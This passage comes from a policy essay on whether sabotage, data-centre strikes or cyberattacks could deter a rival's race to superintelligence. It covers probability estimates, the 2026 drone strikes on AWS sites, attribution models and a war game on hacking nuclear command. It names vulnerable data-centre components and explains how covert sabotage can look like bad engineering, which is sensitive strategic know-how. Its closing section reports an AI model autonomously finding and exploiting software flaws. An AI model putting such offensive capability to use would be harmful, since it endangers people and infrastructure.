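In his later essay, Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. He breaks it into three steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the steps before it have happened:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This would mean that the Communist Party fell or that China ceased to be a great power. Delaney puts the chance at about 70%.
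2. China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
3. The United States backs down "rather than risk WW3". He puts this at about 60% too.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's personal judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. It would be about 39% if each were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower.

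Delaney counts a delay of six months or more as success, a much lower bar than a lasting end to the race, which he thinks would depend on whether each side could verify that the other was complying. His definition also leaves out the most effective form of deterrence, in which the threat alone persuades Washington never to race. China would then have no reason to attack, so the second step wouldn't take place. Delaney recognises that a government expecting both an attack and its own retreat might choose not to race, or at least not to do so visibly. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to how often the threat would work without an attack.

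The estimate combines prevention with shared risk, because its second step requires sabotage to slow the American project and its third requires Americans to fear what would happen next. Delaney thinks Americans would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might make retreat easier by agreeing to limit its own AI. But American hawks might treat retreat as weakness, and China's record of issuing "final warnings" with few consequences could lead Washington to think China was bluffing.

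On the same figures, there is about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. A refusal wouldn't necessarily lead to war, because Washington might continue its project at better-protected sites. But a Chinese leader who shared Delaney's view would expect the United States to refuse after two in five effective attacks, and would then have to decide whether to escalate or accept that the threat had failed.

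## Whether strikes on data centres carry enough risk to coerce

A missile strike carries the shared risk of war that hidden tampering mostly lacks, but to coerce, it has to be dangerous enough to frighten the victim and limited enough that the attacker would really launch it. A strike that meets one condition may fail the other. If an American drone burned out the cooling plant of one Chinese data centre and hurt nobody, Beijing could repair the plant, protest and carry on, since hardly anyone would expect so small an attack to end in nuclear war. If American missiles destroyed thirty sites across China in an hour, Chinese leaders would have every reason to fear what came next, but beforehand they would have had good reason to doubt that any American president would give the order.

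### The attack on Amazon's data centres in March 2026

The first direct evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres came on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against the public cloud, meaning computing that a company rents out to customers.

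According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Late on 3 March, more than two days after the attack, Amazon said only that recovery in the Emirates was making progress, so repairs there were still unfinished.

The disruption stayed local, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world. AWS divides its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones, and other sites in a zone can take over when one fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing a single data centre would therefore matter little to Amazon. If several failed in the same zone, the remaining sites might not have enough capacity to take over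 their work.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to the Fars news agency, Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. This fits poorly with Amazon's account, in which a drone landed near the building. RUSI considers it highly likely that the attack on the two sites in the Emirates was deliberate. The drones were accurate enough to hit such large buildings, and another Iranian agency, Tasnim, afterwards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

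RUSI suggests Iran may have had several motives at once. It could punish the Gulf states by frightening off the foreign technology companies they had courted, hurt the American stock market, and disrupt daily life. It might also damage computing that American or Israeli forces relied on, though Iran almost certainly didn't know whether they used those buildings. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but as of 9 March it was unclear whether the attack had affected any of it.

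AWS advised its customers to move their work out of the region. Chris McGuire, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. Governments also came under more pressure to treat data centres as critical infrastructure. If Iran hoped to drive investors away, it had limited success. Money is still going into very large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman, according to an article on data centre warfare from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point.

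### What the Gulf attack can show about a peacetime strike

Washington and Beijing would learn little from this case about how the other would respond to a peacetime strike. Schelling's threat depends on the danger of war, and Iran and the United States were already at war. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither do the Emirates or Bahrain, where the data centres stood. Nor was Iran trying to stop anyone from training a model. A Chinese missile landing in Texas in peacetime would also be a far bigger event than an Iranian drone over Dubai on the second day of a war, when it was one attack among many.

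The case is better evidence of how easily an attacker can damage a data centre. Brookings, a research institution in Washington, describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, but the cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines stand in the open. An attacker who destroys enough of the cooling can shut down a site without touching the computers.

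An AI training run is in one way more fragile than the services that failed in the Gulf. It may need tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so another site can't take over in a few seconds as it might for a payments app. But developers who keep a saved copy of the unfinished model elsewhere lose only the days or weeks of training since that copy was made, plus the time needed to find as many chips again.

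Experts who spoke to Kahn and other reporters expect more such attacks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the Gulf strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and said later ones would not be confined to the Middle East. If he is right, governments may come to see a damaged data centre as an ordinary loss, like a damaged refinery. Limited strikes would then be easier to order but would frighten the victim less.

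### How many sites, and for how long

An attacker that wanted to stop a national AI effort would have to hit many places. The Modern War Institute imagines an economy that relies on "a few dozen high-powered digital megacampuses", while Mazarr, who counts a wider range of AI-related targets, refers to hundreds. Even at the lower figure, the operation would be large. Suppose a country has 30 equal campuses and the attacker wants to disable 27 of them. If each has four separate power or cooling plants, the attacker needs 108 hits. If air defences stop half of the missiles, it has to launch 216, nearly all of them at the homeland of a nuclear power whose leaders can't be sure what the missiles carry.

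The delay might still be short, because a country that is building fast soon replaces what it loses. The table assumes, for illustration, that a country's AI computing capacity doubles every year, that the attacker strikes once, and that construction continues as planned. The rows compare the capacity the project needs with the country's capacity just before the attack.

| Capacity the project needs | Delay if the attack destroys half of existing capacity | Delay if it destroys 90% |
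|---|---|---|
| The same as before the attack | 7 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 4 months | 6 months |
| Four times as much | 2 months | 4 months |

An early attack achieves least, because most of the computers the project will eventually use don't exist yet. If the attacker waits until an attack would achieve more, the project will be nearly finished and it may already be too late.

To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to keep bombing. If it destroyed 90% of existing capacity and then 90% of everything the country built afterwards, the delay would be about three years and four months in every row. That would mean years of air attacks on a nuclear power, which is hard to distinguish from the war the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.

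The victim can also reassign its surviving chips to the work that matters most. Suppose its leading project used a quarter of the country's AI chips, and an attack then destroyed half of all the chips in the country. If the government gave that project all the remaining chips, it would have twice as many as before the attack. A limited strike could therefore speed up the work it was meant to stop, by prompting a government to take over an effort it had previously left to private companies.

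These figures could be too low. Insurers and investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy had threatened to bomb, and a government might not be able to replace their money. The attacker could also hit the few factories that make the most advanced chips, which would reduce future supply much more than destroying existing chips would. But such an attack works best years before the project is finished, when evidence of danger is weakest. The American companies' most important supplier is in Taiwan, so a Chinese attack on it would also risk a war over Taiwan.

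A delay of a few months could still be worth a great deal to the attacker. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language Canadian site 华侨网, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads China by months in frontier models. On the table's assumptions, a Chinese strike that destroyed half of American capacity might erase most or all of that lead. That makes the threat of a strike more believable, because Beijing would gain something even if Washington refused to stop. But the strike would not make Washington stop, and afterwards the two countries would be racing at nearly the same pace.

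### The CNAS report on stopping a Chinese breakthrough

The most discussed proposal for such strikes is more cautious than its publicity suggests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He considers how the United States and China would behave if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed or were about to, but doesn't predict whether it will arrive. AGI here means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

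None of Stokes's nine recommendations to American policymakers is to bomb anything. The closest is to hold a scenario exercise testing "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes discusses strikes as an option for a state that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes him as calling bombing the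 most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

*US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*) reports that the options include preventive strikes, made before China has AGI. Government agencies would have to decide which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

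So Stokes proposes planning for a strike but doesn't ask Washington to threaten one. A secret plan puts no pressure on Beijing, though a published discussion by a former official might, if Chinese leaders thought it reflected official thinking. His analysis also weakens the case for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power. He adds that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case a president would have no clear moment to order a preventive strike.

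Much of the reaction was hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, told the *South China Morning Post* that attacking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". An AI incident monitor hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the proposal as a hazard in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The entry was partly written by AI and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

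Chinese-language commentators treated the idea as a provocation. In *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), 看看新闻 reported the response of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline that blamed American anxiety for what it called wild talk of attacking Chinese data centres. 华侨网 noted that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but thought that discussing such attacks in public would make the atmosphere more hostile.

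Neither response suggests that China should slow down. Two news items about a threat that no government made are weak evidence, but they show that a real threat could fail if the target took it as proof that it was winning. Hartung's reaction points to another problem. Chinese leaders can read American newspapers and would know how much opposition a president would face at home.

### Whether a government would find a strike worthwhile

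Burdette and Demelash apply their framework of variables for preventive attack to three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They treat AGI as a political problem and assume rapid technical progress. They conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

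Their second finding is that a state with AGI is more likely to attack than a laggard, contrary to the usual picture of a desperate laggard attacking the leader. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology is worth and may expect its new abilities to help it win, while a laggard has to rely on a forecast of its value and has weaker forces. If so, the most worrying strike would come from a country that had just built AGI and saw its rival a few months behind. Stokes has the laggard attacking, which is less likely on this analysis.

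In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. To escape this vulnerability, a state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Both are extremely complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. The other side can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver its weapons by other means. A first strike that destroyed 99% of an arsenal of 500 warheads would leave five, enough to destroy several cities.

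If Fearon is right, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. A state whose data centres were struck would still have its nuclear forces, so a strike would always carry some risk of nuclear war. But the attacker would have less reason to accept that risk, because its rival's success would not leave it defenceless. Fearon does think AGI would bring other dangers, such as small groups building biological weapons.

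As with doubts about whether a project will succeed, the effect on the threat depends on who accepts Fearon's argument. The threat would be strongest if Washington thought Fearon was wrong and Beijing thought he was right, but neither government can arrange this.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the same volume, warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". Such a state would find even a very risky strike worthwhile, but it might see no point in warning its rival, and without a warning it can't coerce the rival.

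### What makes one strike more dangerous than another

An attacker can make a strike more or less dangerous by choosing its target, and the target's location probably matters most. The Modern War Institute observes that their location gives data centres inside the United States and China some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. An American-run site abroad is a more tempting target. One example is the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. China could hit it without attacking American territory, and Washington would have to decide whether to go to war with China over a site in the Emirates. But because the site is abroad, the strike would also put less pressure on Washington, which could move the work to the United States.

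Even an attack on a nuclear power's homeland does not have to lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. But India said it was responding to a terrorist attack, and the two sides had fought each other in a limited way before. Neither the United States nor China has ever bombed the other's mainland, so their leaders would have no earlier exchange to guide them.

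Deaths would make it harder for the victim's leaders not to retaliate. If Pauly and McDermott are right that anger can push leaders into choices they would otherwise avoid, an attacker who wants to create only a small risk should strike when few people are in the building. The attacker could telephone a warning first, but engineers could use the time to copy the trained model to another site. A strike on the researchers might delay the project for longer than one on replaceable machines, but would also be the most likely to make the public demand revenge.

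A data centre used by armed forces would be legally easier to justify attacking but more dangerous to hit, since the victim could mistake the purpose of the attack. RUSI explains that the laws of war protect a data centre that does only civilian work. If armed forces use it too, an attack may be lawful, provided that the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, including the loss of services. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all.

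The attacker often can't find out which kind of site it is targeting. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each customer's data, and they can move work between buildings. A data centre that served only banks one day might process satellite images for an army the next. This puts part of the danger outside the attacker's control, as Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance requires. But the attacker also needs to know roughly how large the danger is, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

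### A series of limited strikes

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that Chinese leaders might expect a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, to disrupt an American project without bringing full nuclear retaliation. This is plausible for a conventional attack but seems very optimistic for a nuclear one, since any nuclear explosion on American soil would create very strong pressure to respond in kind. But if both governments were confident that a conventional attack would stay limited, the victim would have little to fear beyond physical damage and a few months' delay.

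The coercive pressure of a strike has to come from what might follow it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a single round in which the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whichever the other chooses, so both sabotage. Because there is only one round, neither has to fear a later attack. The paper's later models add repeated rounds and possible pre-emptive strikes, which brings them closer to a situation in which strikes could coerce.

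Suppose that Washington launches one limited strike a week until Beijing halts its AI project, that each strike carries a 3% risk of nuclear war, and that Washington will halt its own project too. With the values used earlier for two identical states, Beijing would stop if it expected a further risk of more than 10%. It would therefore carry on if it expected Washington to give up after two more strikes, which carry a combined risk of about 6%, but stop if it expected four, which carry more than 11%. Washington would be willing to run a total risk of 33%, which is enough for thirteen strikes.

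On these numbers, limited strikes can coerce Beijing, but whether they do depends on how long Beijing expects them to continue. The first strike is mainly evidence about that. It shows that Washington is willing to attack once, but American allies and voters would soon demand an end to the attacks, so Beijing might reasonably expect fewer than four.

If Washington demanded that China halt alone, the series of strikes would fail with the same values. Washington would be willing to launch at most sixteen strikes, and Beijing would hold out even if it expected all sixteen.

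The example also assumes that China doesn't retaliate. If Beijing answered each strike by hitting an American data centre, the risk might rise to 6% a week. Beijing would then pass its limit after two more weeks, and Washington would reach its own after six weeks instead of thirteen. The faster increase could bring an early settlement, but the strikes on American data centres might also make Congress unwilling to accept the mutual halt on which the example depends.

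## Cyber operations as a way of raising the risk

A rival can easily believe a threat to hack its AI project, but hacking creates the kind of pressure Schelling described only if the rival notices the attack, knows who is responsible and fears what it could lead to. Hackers usually work in secret, which makes all three less likely.

A cyberattack is less frightening if the target may fail to notice it or to trace it, and these two losses multiply. Suppose Beijing would see a 4% risk of war in any American cyberattack that it noticed and traced to Washington. If it notices only half of the attacks and can trace only half of those, an American attack frightens it on average no more than a 1% risk would. Washington could raise that figure by claiming its attacks openly, but it would then give up much of what makes hacking attractive.

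### An attack that looks like bad engineering

Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, is the best-known case of a state secretly delaying a rival's strategic project. Around 2008, scientists at the Natanz plant noticed that too many of their centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were failing. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10% would fail in normal operation, while the rate at Natanz was perhaps above 20%. The monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials didn't know whether to blame bad parts, incompetence or sabotage, and they fired scientists and shut down large blocks of machines.

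A coding error let Stuxnet spread to computers outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus found it. Until then Iran had no reason to fear escalation, because it didn't know that a foreign state was attacking it.

Vićić and her co-authors argue that hidden sabotage can still help to coerce a government, but by making it less confident that its project will succeed. The government weighs the cost of continuing, such as sanctions, against the chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100 and continuing costs 30. The government should continue only if it thinks the chance of success is above 30%. Unexplained failures might lower its estimate from 40% to 25%, and it would then give up without learning of the attack.

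This tactic works less well once the victim expects it. A government that suspects sabotage will stop treating every failure as evidence against its own engineers, and its estimate will rise again. In the extreme case that Vićić and colleagues model, the saboteur gains nothing but can't stop, because the victim already allows for sabotage and would grow even more confident if the attacks ended.

Such tampering could also make a separate threat of war more effective. In an earlier example, a rival that would have given way at a 10% risk of war would do so at about 2% if it doubted its own project. Washington could therefore gain by secretly making Chinese engineers doubt themselves. It would lose this advantage if it announced that it was ready to sabotage Chinese training runs, because Beijing would then have another explanation for every failure. Publicly threatening sabotage and secretly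 using it to spread self-doubt make each other less effective.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

A victim that knows it is under attack may still not know who is responsible. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered that hackers were taking data from its networks. Investigators traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

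Attackers can also create such confusion on purpose. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses both cases to introduce a mathematical model of deterrence when the victim can't be sure who attacked.

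In the model there are several possible attackers and one defender, and at most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees some evidence, which may point to the right attacker, the wrong one or no attack at all. Let *b* be the probability, given this evidence, that a particular suspect is guilty. Retaliating against an innocent state costs the defender 1, and retaliating against the guilty one brings a benefit of *y*. Counting that benefit even-handedly, the defender retaliates if

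*y* > 1 − *b*.

If *y* is a quarter, for example, the defender has to be more than 75% sure before it acts.

A defender's confidence about who attacked it depends on the technical evidence and on how aggressive it believes each suspect to be. When one state becomes more aggressive, the defender blames that state for more attacks and suspects the others less. The others then run less risk by attacking, so they attack more. Suspicion for a Russian attack could fall on North Korea, for example, because North Korea already had a reputation for hacking.

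One inference from the model is that threatening an AI project in public can make it safer for a third country to attack it. Suppose Beijing thinks that the United States and Russia are equally likely to sabotage its largest training run, and that the technical evidence can't distinguish them. If an attack occurs, Beijing will put the chance that it was American at 50%. If Washington had already issued a threat that made it seem three times as likely to attack, that figure would be 75%, and a Russian saboteur would be much less likely to be blamed. Some of the attacks that push Beijing and Washington toward war could then be Russian.

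Russian interference could add to the pressure on Beijing, but Washington couldn't call off the Russian hackers if Beijing gave way. Beijing might halt its project and still suffer attacks that it blamed on Washington.

Better detection doesn't always help the victim. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but it is about 76% sure when the evidence points to Israel and certain when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia. Because they fear retaliation, Israel takes only 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%.

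Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who launched an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those attacks, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. That makes Iran less sure who launched the attacks that look Israeli, since more of them may now be Saudi. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both states attack whenever they can.

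The model is also relevant to the proposal, described earlier, that Washington should promise massive retaliation for any sabotage of American AI. In the model, a defender gains by committing in advance, but it shouldn't promise to retaliate more than it otherwise would after every kind of evidence. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may do better to promise less.

### Why revealing a cyber weapon can destroy it

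A government could avoid much of this confusion by saying openly that it can shut down a rival's data centres and will do so unless its demands are met. The rival will want proof, but providing it may make the weapon useless. A cyber weapon usually relies on a flaw that the victim doesn't know about, or on hidden access to its systems. If the government describes or demonstrates the weapon, the rival knows where to look and can fix the flaw or close off the access. War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence policy, contrasts this with a public missile test, after which the state still has a working design.

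If the threatener offers no proof, the rival has only the threatener's word to go on. In Welburn, Grana and Schwindt's (2019) model of cyber deterrence, a state can signal its strength only through "cheap talk", meaning claims that nobody can check and that a weak state can make as easily as a strong one. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, reports no evidence from war games that cyber operations send effective signals, partly because the other side struggles to connect an action with its effect.

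Secret access is also a poor basis for a lasting threat. The rival might update its software at any time for unrelated reasons and unknowingly close the security gap. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this a commitment problem, because a state with a temporary advantage has to exploit it before it disappears. A threatener that may lose its access has a reason to attack first and negotiate afterwards, instead of giving the rival time to comply.

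One way out is for Washington to use up one of its cyber weapons by briefly cutting the power to a Chinese data centre, admitting responsibility, and saying that it had similar access elsewhere. That would show only that it had got into one site. Beijing would then search its other sites, so the demonstration would become less convincing with each passing week.

### How people respond to a cyberattack

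Even a victim that knows who hacked it may not expect the dispute to get worse. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with a survey experiment on Americans. In the design that Schneider presents, each respondent considers an attack on an American power plant. The attack is cyber, conventional or nuclear and causes economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout, which makes nine scenarios. By comparing attacks with the same consequences, the researchers could separate people's reaction to the weapon from their reaction to the harm.

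Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) report in *Responding to Uncertainty* that people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. According to a Washington Post account of what seems to be the same survey, there were about 1,000 respondents, and many of them wouldn't endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike.

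*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports another survey, in which 800 online respondents chose from a range of responses to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred more aggressive options. In related simulations, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. These players were not Chinese officials, and neither survey asked about an attack on a project that a government considered vital to its survival.

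Secrecy seems to explain part of this restraint. In their own survey experiment, Hedgecock and Sukin found that support for retaliation depends more on how certain the public is of the culprit, and how soon it finds out, than on the type of attack or the damage. In *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) surveyed 2,025 Americans and also found less support for retaliation when the attribution was less certain. But their respondents were more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to an ally than to a rival. If Chinese opinion works the same way, doubtful evidence would protect Washington less after an attack on China than after one on France.

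Officials and officers may read more into cyber operations than the public does. *The cyber spiral?*, a Stanford dissertation, finds in survey experiments that experienced practitioners treat military action in cyberspace as a kind of signal but consider it much less escalatory than physical force. In a separate study of games, it finds little evidence that significant moves change what players already believe about each other. A hacking campaign could therefore show Beijing that Washington was displeased without persuading it that Washington would risk a war.

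### What past disputes suggest

Schneider cites two quantitative studies of real attacks, one by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness and the other by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, which also found no sign of escalation in response to cyber operations. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, note that no cyberattack had yet drawn an armed response in peacetime. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed hackers working for Hamas, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

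Borghard and Lonergan (2019) offer a practical reason for this, which is that cyber operations can usually do only limited damage, so a government will rarely think one is worth answering with armed force. This restraint helps keep the peace, but it makes cyber operations less useful for brinkmanship, which relies on the risk of escalation.

A record of cyberattacks that drew no armed response puts a rough upper limit on the risk each one carried. Suppose there had been a hundred serious cyberattacks between states and none had led to an armed response. If each had carried a 3% risk of one, the chance of such a record would be about 5%, so a risk of that size would be unlikely but possible. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance would be less than one in 30,000. In the earlier example of two identical states, a threat had to create a risk of *nuclear* war above 10% to make Beijing accept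 even a mutual halt. A single ordinary cyberattack almost certainly creates a much smaller risk than that.

The record applies less clearly to a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Defense Department, examined the claim that cyber operations give great powers a way out of confrontations, and urged rigour in judging how effective such operations are in competition, crises and war. Healey and Jervis think hacking can work as a "pressure release" in relative peace, because it lets a government respond without killing anyone. When war already seems likely, hacking may instead inflame the dispute, since each side has more reason to strike the other's networks first. They call this reversal the "escalation inversion".

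A threatener may not be able to increase the danger smoothly by hacking a little more each week. The danger may stay close to zero for months and then rise steeply once both sides have put their forces on alert. In that case the rival would feel too little danger early on to give way in time.

### Hacking nuclear command in a war game

A cyberattack on the systems that leaders use to control their nuclear weapons would be the most likely to frighten a nuclear power. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game to see what people do when they can launch such an attack and how they respond when threatened with one. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at eleven locations that included the Naval War College and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina.

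Each team played the cabinet of a fictional state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed to rule it. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a secret way to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some teams received both the exploit and this warning, and some received neither.

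| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Chose nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | 0% |

Many strategists had expected teams with vulnerable command systems to fire first, because a state that might lose control of its arsenal has a reason to do so. None of the teams that had this vulnerability but could not reach the other side's command system fired first. Among their players, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One team wanted to avoid nuclear war because the other side could reach its command system and it could not reach the other side's.

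This is the study's most encouraging finding for a threatener, because it means that fear of a cyberattack can hold a nuclear power back. But the vulnerable teams in the game received established intelligence that the exploit existed and would probably work. A real threatener would have to convince the other government of this without revealing enough for it to repair the flaw.

The exploit also emboldened the teams that held it. In the second scenario, forty-three teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty used only the exploit, nineteen combined it with other kinds of attack, and four did not use it. The players described it as a less escalatory option because it was covert. A little over 30% of the teams that had no exploit in that scenario wrote one into their plans anyway.

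Players who used the exploit were attacking a nuclear power's most sensitive system, yet many considered this the cautious choice. A government that made the same mistake over an AI project could take a far greater risk than it would knowingly accept.

Some vulnerable teams responded by giving up control themselves. So that a cyberattack could not disarm them, they delegated the decision to launch to lower commanders or handed it to an automatic system. One team planned to let commanders retaliate for a successful hack as well as for a nuclear strike, and to tell the other side. Here the victim of the hack makes the threat that leaves something to chance. If Washington hacked Chinese command systems to force a halt in AI development, Beijing could answer by making an accidental launch more likely, and Washington would then have to decide whether to withdraw.

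Teams used nuclear weapons in only 9% of the second-scenario games, which is about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21% and 11% could be due to chance. Teams also had no live opponent, and their decisions in the first scenario did not carry over into the second. The game could therefore show what one side planned to do, but not whether two sides would push each other to escalate.

A state could also cause this kind of fear unintentionally. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear power might mistake espionage on its networks for preparation to attack its nuclear deterrent. If a Chinese AI cluster shared networks with the armed forces, American espionage meant only to monitor training might alarm the people responsible for China's nuclear missiles.

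### Whether runaway damage is the chance Schelling meant

Malicious software can spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya did in June 2017. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, which targeted Ukraine and began with an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware then wiped computers at companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk, and reached firms in Russia itself. Healey and Jervis treat the attack as an example of reckless global havoc.

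Schelling's threat depends on an uncontrolled risk of war. Whoever released NotPetya gave up control over the damage, as if stepping onto Schelling's slope. The attack caused great commercial harm in countries with powerful armed forces, including several NATO members, but none of these countries went to war over it. Much of the harm also fell on bystanders, such as a shipping company in Copenhagen, which had no power to grant whatever the attackers wanted from Ukraine.

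The attackers also could not offer to stop the damage in return for a concession, since the software spread by itself. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) proposes that states declare that they design cyber weapons whose effects they can reverse. It offers this as a way to build confidence between governments, but a coercer also needs to be able to reverse the damage. Beijing has more reason to halt a project if the Americans can really restore its data centres the next day.

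Stuxnet also spread to computers all over the world, but its designers had set it to do damage only in specific conditions that matched the plant at Natanz. Its escape exposed the operation but did little harm elsewhere. The makers of a cyber weapon can therefore partly decide in advance how far it can run out of control, but they have less control over which systems it reaches once it is loose. The same software might shut down a payroll office, a hospital, or the warning system of a nuclear-armed state, and only the last would create the kind of danger that Schelling had in mind. A government that released such software to frighten Beijing couldn't tell whether the risk of war was one in ten thousand or one in ten.

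### How AI hacking could change speed, attribution and control

All of this evidence comes from attacks that people planned and mostly carried out by hand. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to thirteen months). The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100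 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, reporting on the same tests, writes that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In May 2026, Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* that results still depended on how well people directed such models. Developers have released stronger models since, so these tests probably understate what a state could do by the end of the year.

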